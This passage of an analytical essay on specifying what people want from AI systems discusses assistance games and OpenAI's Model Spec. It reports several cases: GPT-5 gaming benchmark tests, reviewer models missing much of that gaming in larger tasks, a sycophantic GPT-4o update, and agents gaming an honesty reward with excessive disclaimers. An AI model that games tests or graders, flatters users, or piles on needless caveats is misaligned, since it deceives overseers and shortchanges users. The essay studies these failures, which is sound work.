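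Barnett is largely right about everyday understanding. Models meet many requirements that nobody stated, and Claude Opus 5 needed no explanation of why it shouldn't read a colleague's submission. But his second kind of failure still occurs when the intention is clear. GPT-5 gamed more than half of ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, although the prompt included instructions for handling a faulty test. In developers' logs, violations of explicit constraints also outnumber misread intentions. These results support Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding and wanting, although they don't show what, if anything, a model wants. Training that rewards passing tests could produce the same behaviour.

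Some evidence suggests that models judge outcomes less reliably in larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review records of models that had gamed the tests. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of cases in the short exercises, but only 42% to 65% in the larger SWE-bench tasks. Barnett's case rests on ordinary questions, and a model that answers those well can still miss faults in complicated work produced by an agent searching for anything that passes. Newer models may do better, however, and judging code is different from judging right and wrong.

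### Treating the instruction as evidence

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine earns its reward by achieving what the person wants, not by satisfying the literal instruction. The person's instruction and corrections are therefore both evidence about the goal.

Suppose that among users with a list to clean up, 70% want to keep one copy of each number and 30% want to drop every repeated number. "Remove duplicates" is how 80% of the first group would put it, but only 20% of the second, because the rest would say something more explicit. Given those words, the probability that the user wants drop-all is

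0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.

Whether the machine should ask for clarification depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A test is strong evidence of what the program should do, but a program that only looks up the answers the tests expect has almost no value to anyone who wants working software, so the machine has no reason to write one. If a test contradicts the description, the machine has grounds to ask which is wrong.

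Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a machine uncertain about its reward may value human input, but they describe the results in this area as mainly theoretical. The theory assumes that the machine already aims at what the person wants, which is what training has to achieve. The machine also needs realistic estimates, and the HiL-Bench results suggest that current agents are often too confident in their guesses. ImpossibleBench's option to flag a task shows that a setup can encourage some of the right behaviour without solving the larger problem.

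### The Model Spec as source text

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *The New Code*, a talk to software engineers, Grove (2025), who works on alignment at OpenAI, used it to argue that specifications are becoming the real source code. He said that keeping the generated code and deleting the prompts is like shredding the source and preserving the binary. He also estimated that code makes up only 10% to 20% of the value programmers bring and communication the rest, but gave no measurements.

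The Model Spec is a set of plain text files that engineers, lawyers and policy staff can all edit. Grove admits that some nuances are hard to put into words, so each clause has an identifier that leads to a file of challenging prompts that serve as its tests. OpenAI can also use such a specification to train a model. The model answers difficult prompts, a second model grades each answer against the specification, and training reinforces the behaviour that earns high grades.

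Grove's main example is an update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, flattering users at the expense of the truth. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so people could see that the behaviour was a bug rather than a policy, and OpenAI withdrew the update. This is a good argument for having a written specification, but it also shows where the comparison with code fails. If a compiler's output contradicts a clear line of the source, the compiler is faulty. The clause against sycophancy was also clear, but it did not determine how the model behaved, and OpenAI released a model that violated it.

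Grove compares the specification to the US Constitution, with courts that decide unclear cases and precedents that work like tests. His analogy is closer to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of contracts than to programming, because courts supply meaning that the text lacks. In training, the grading model takes the place of the court, and the model being trained learns to satisfy the grader, so the grades become another measure that a model can game. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.
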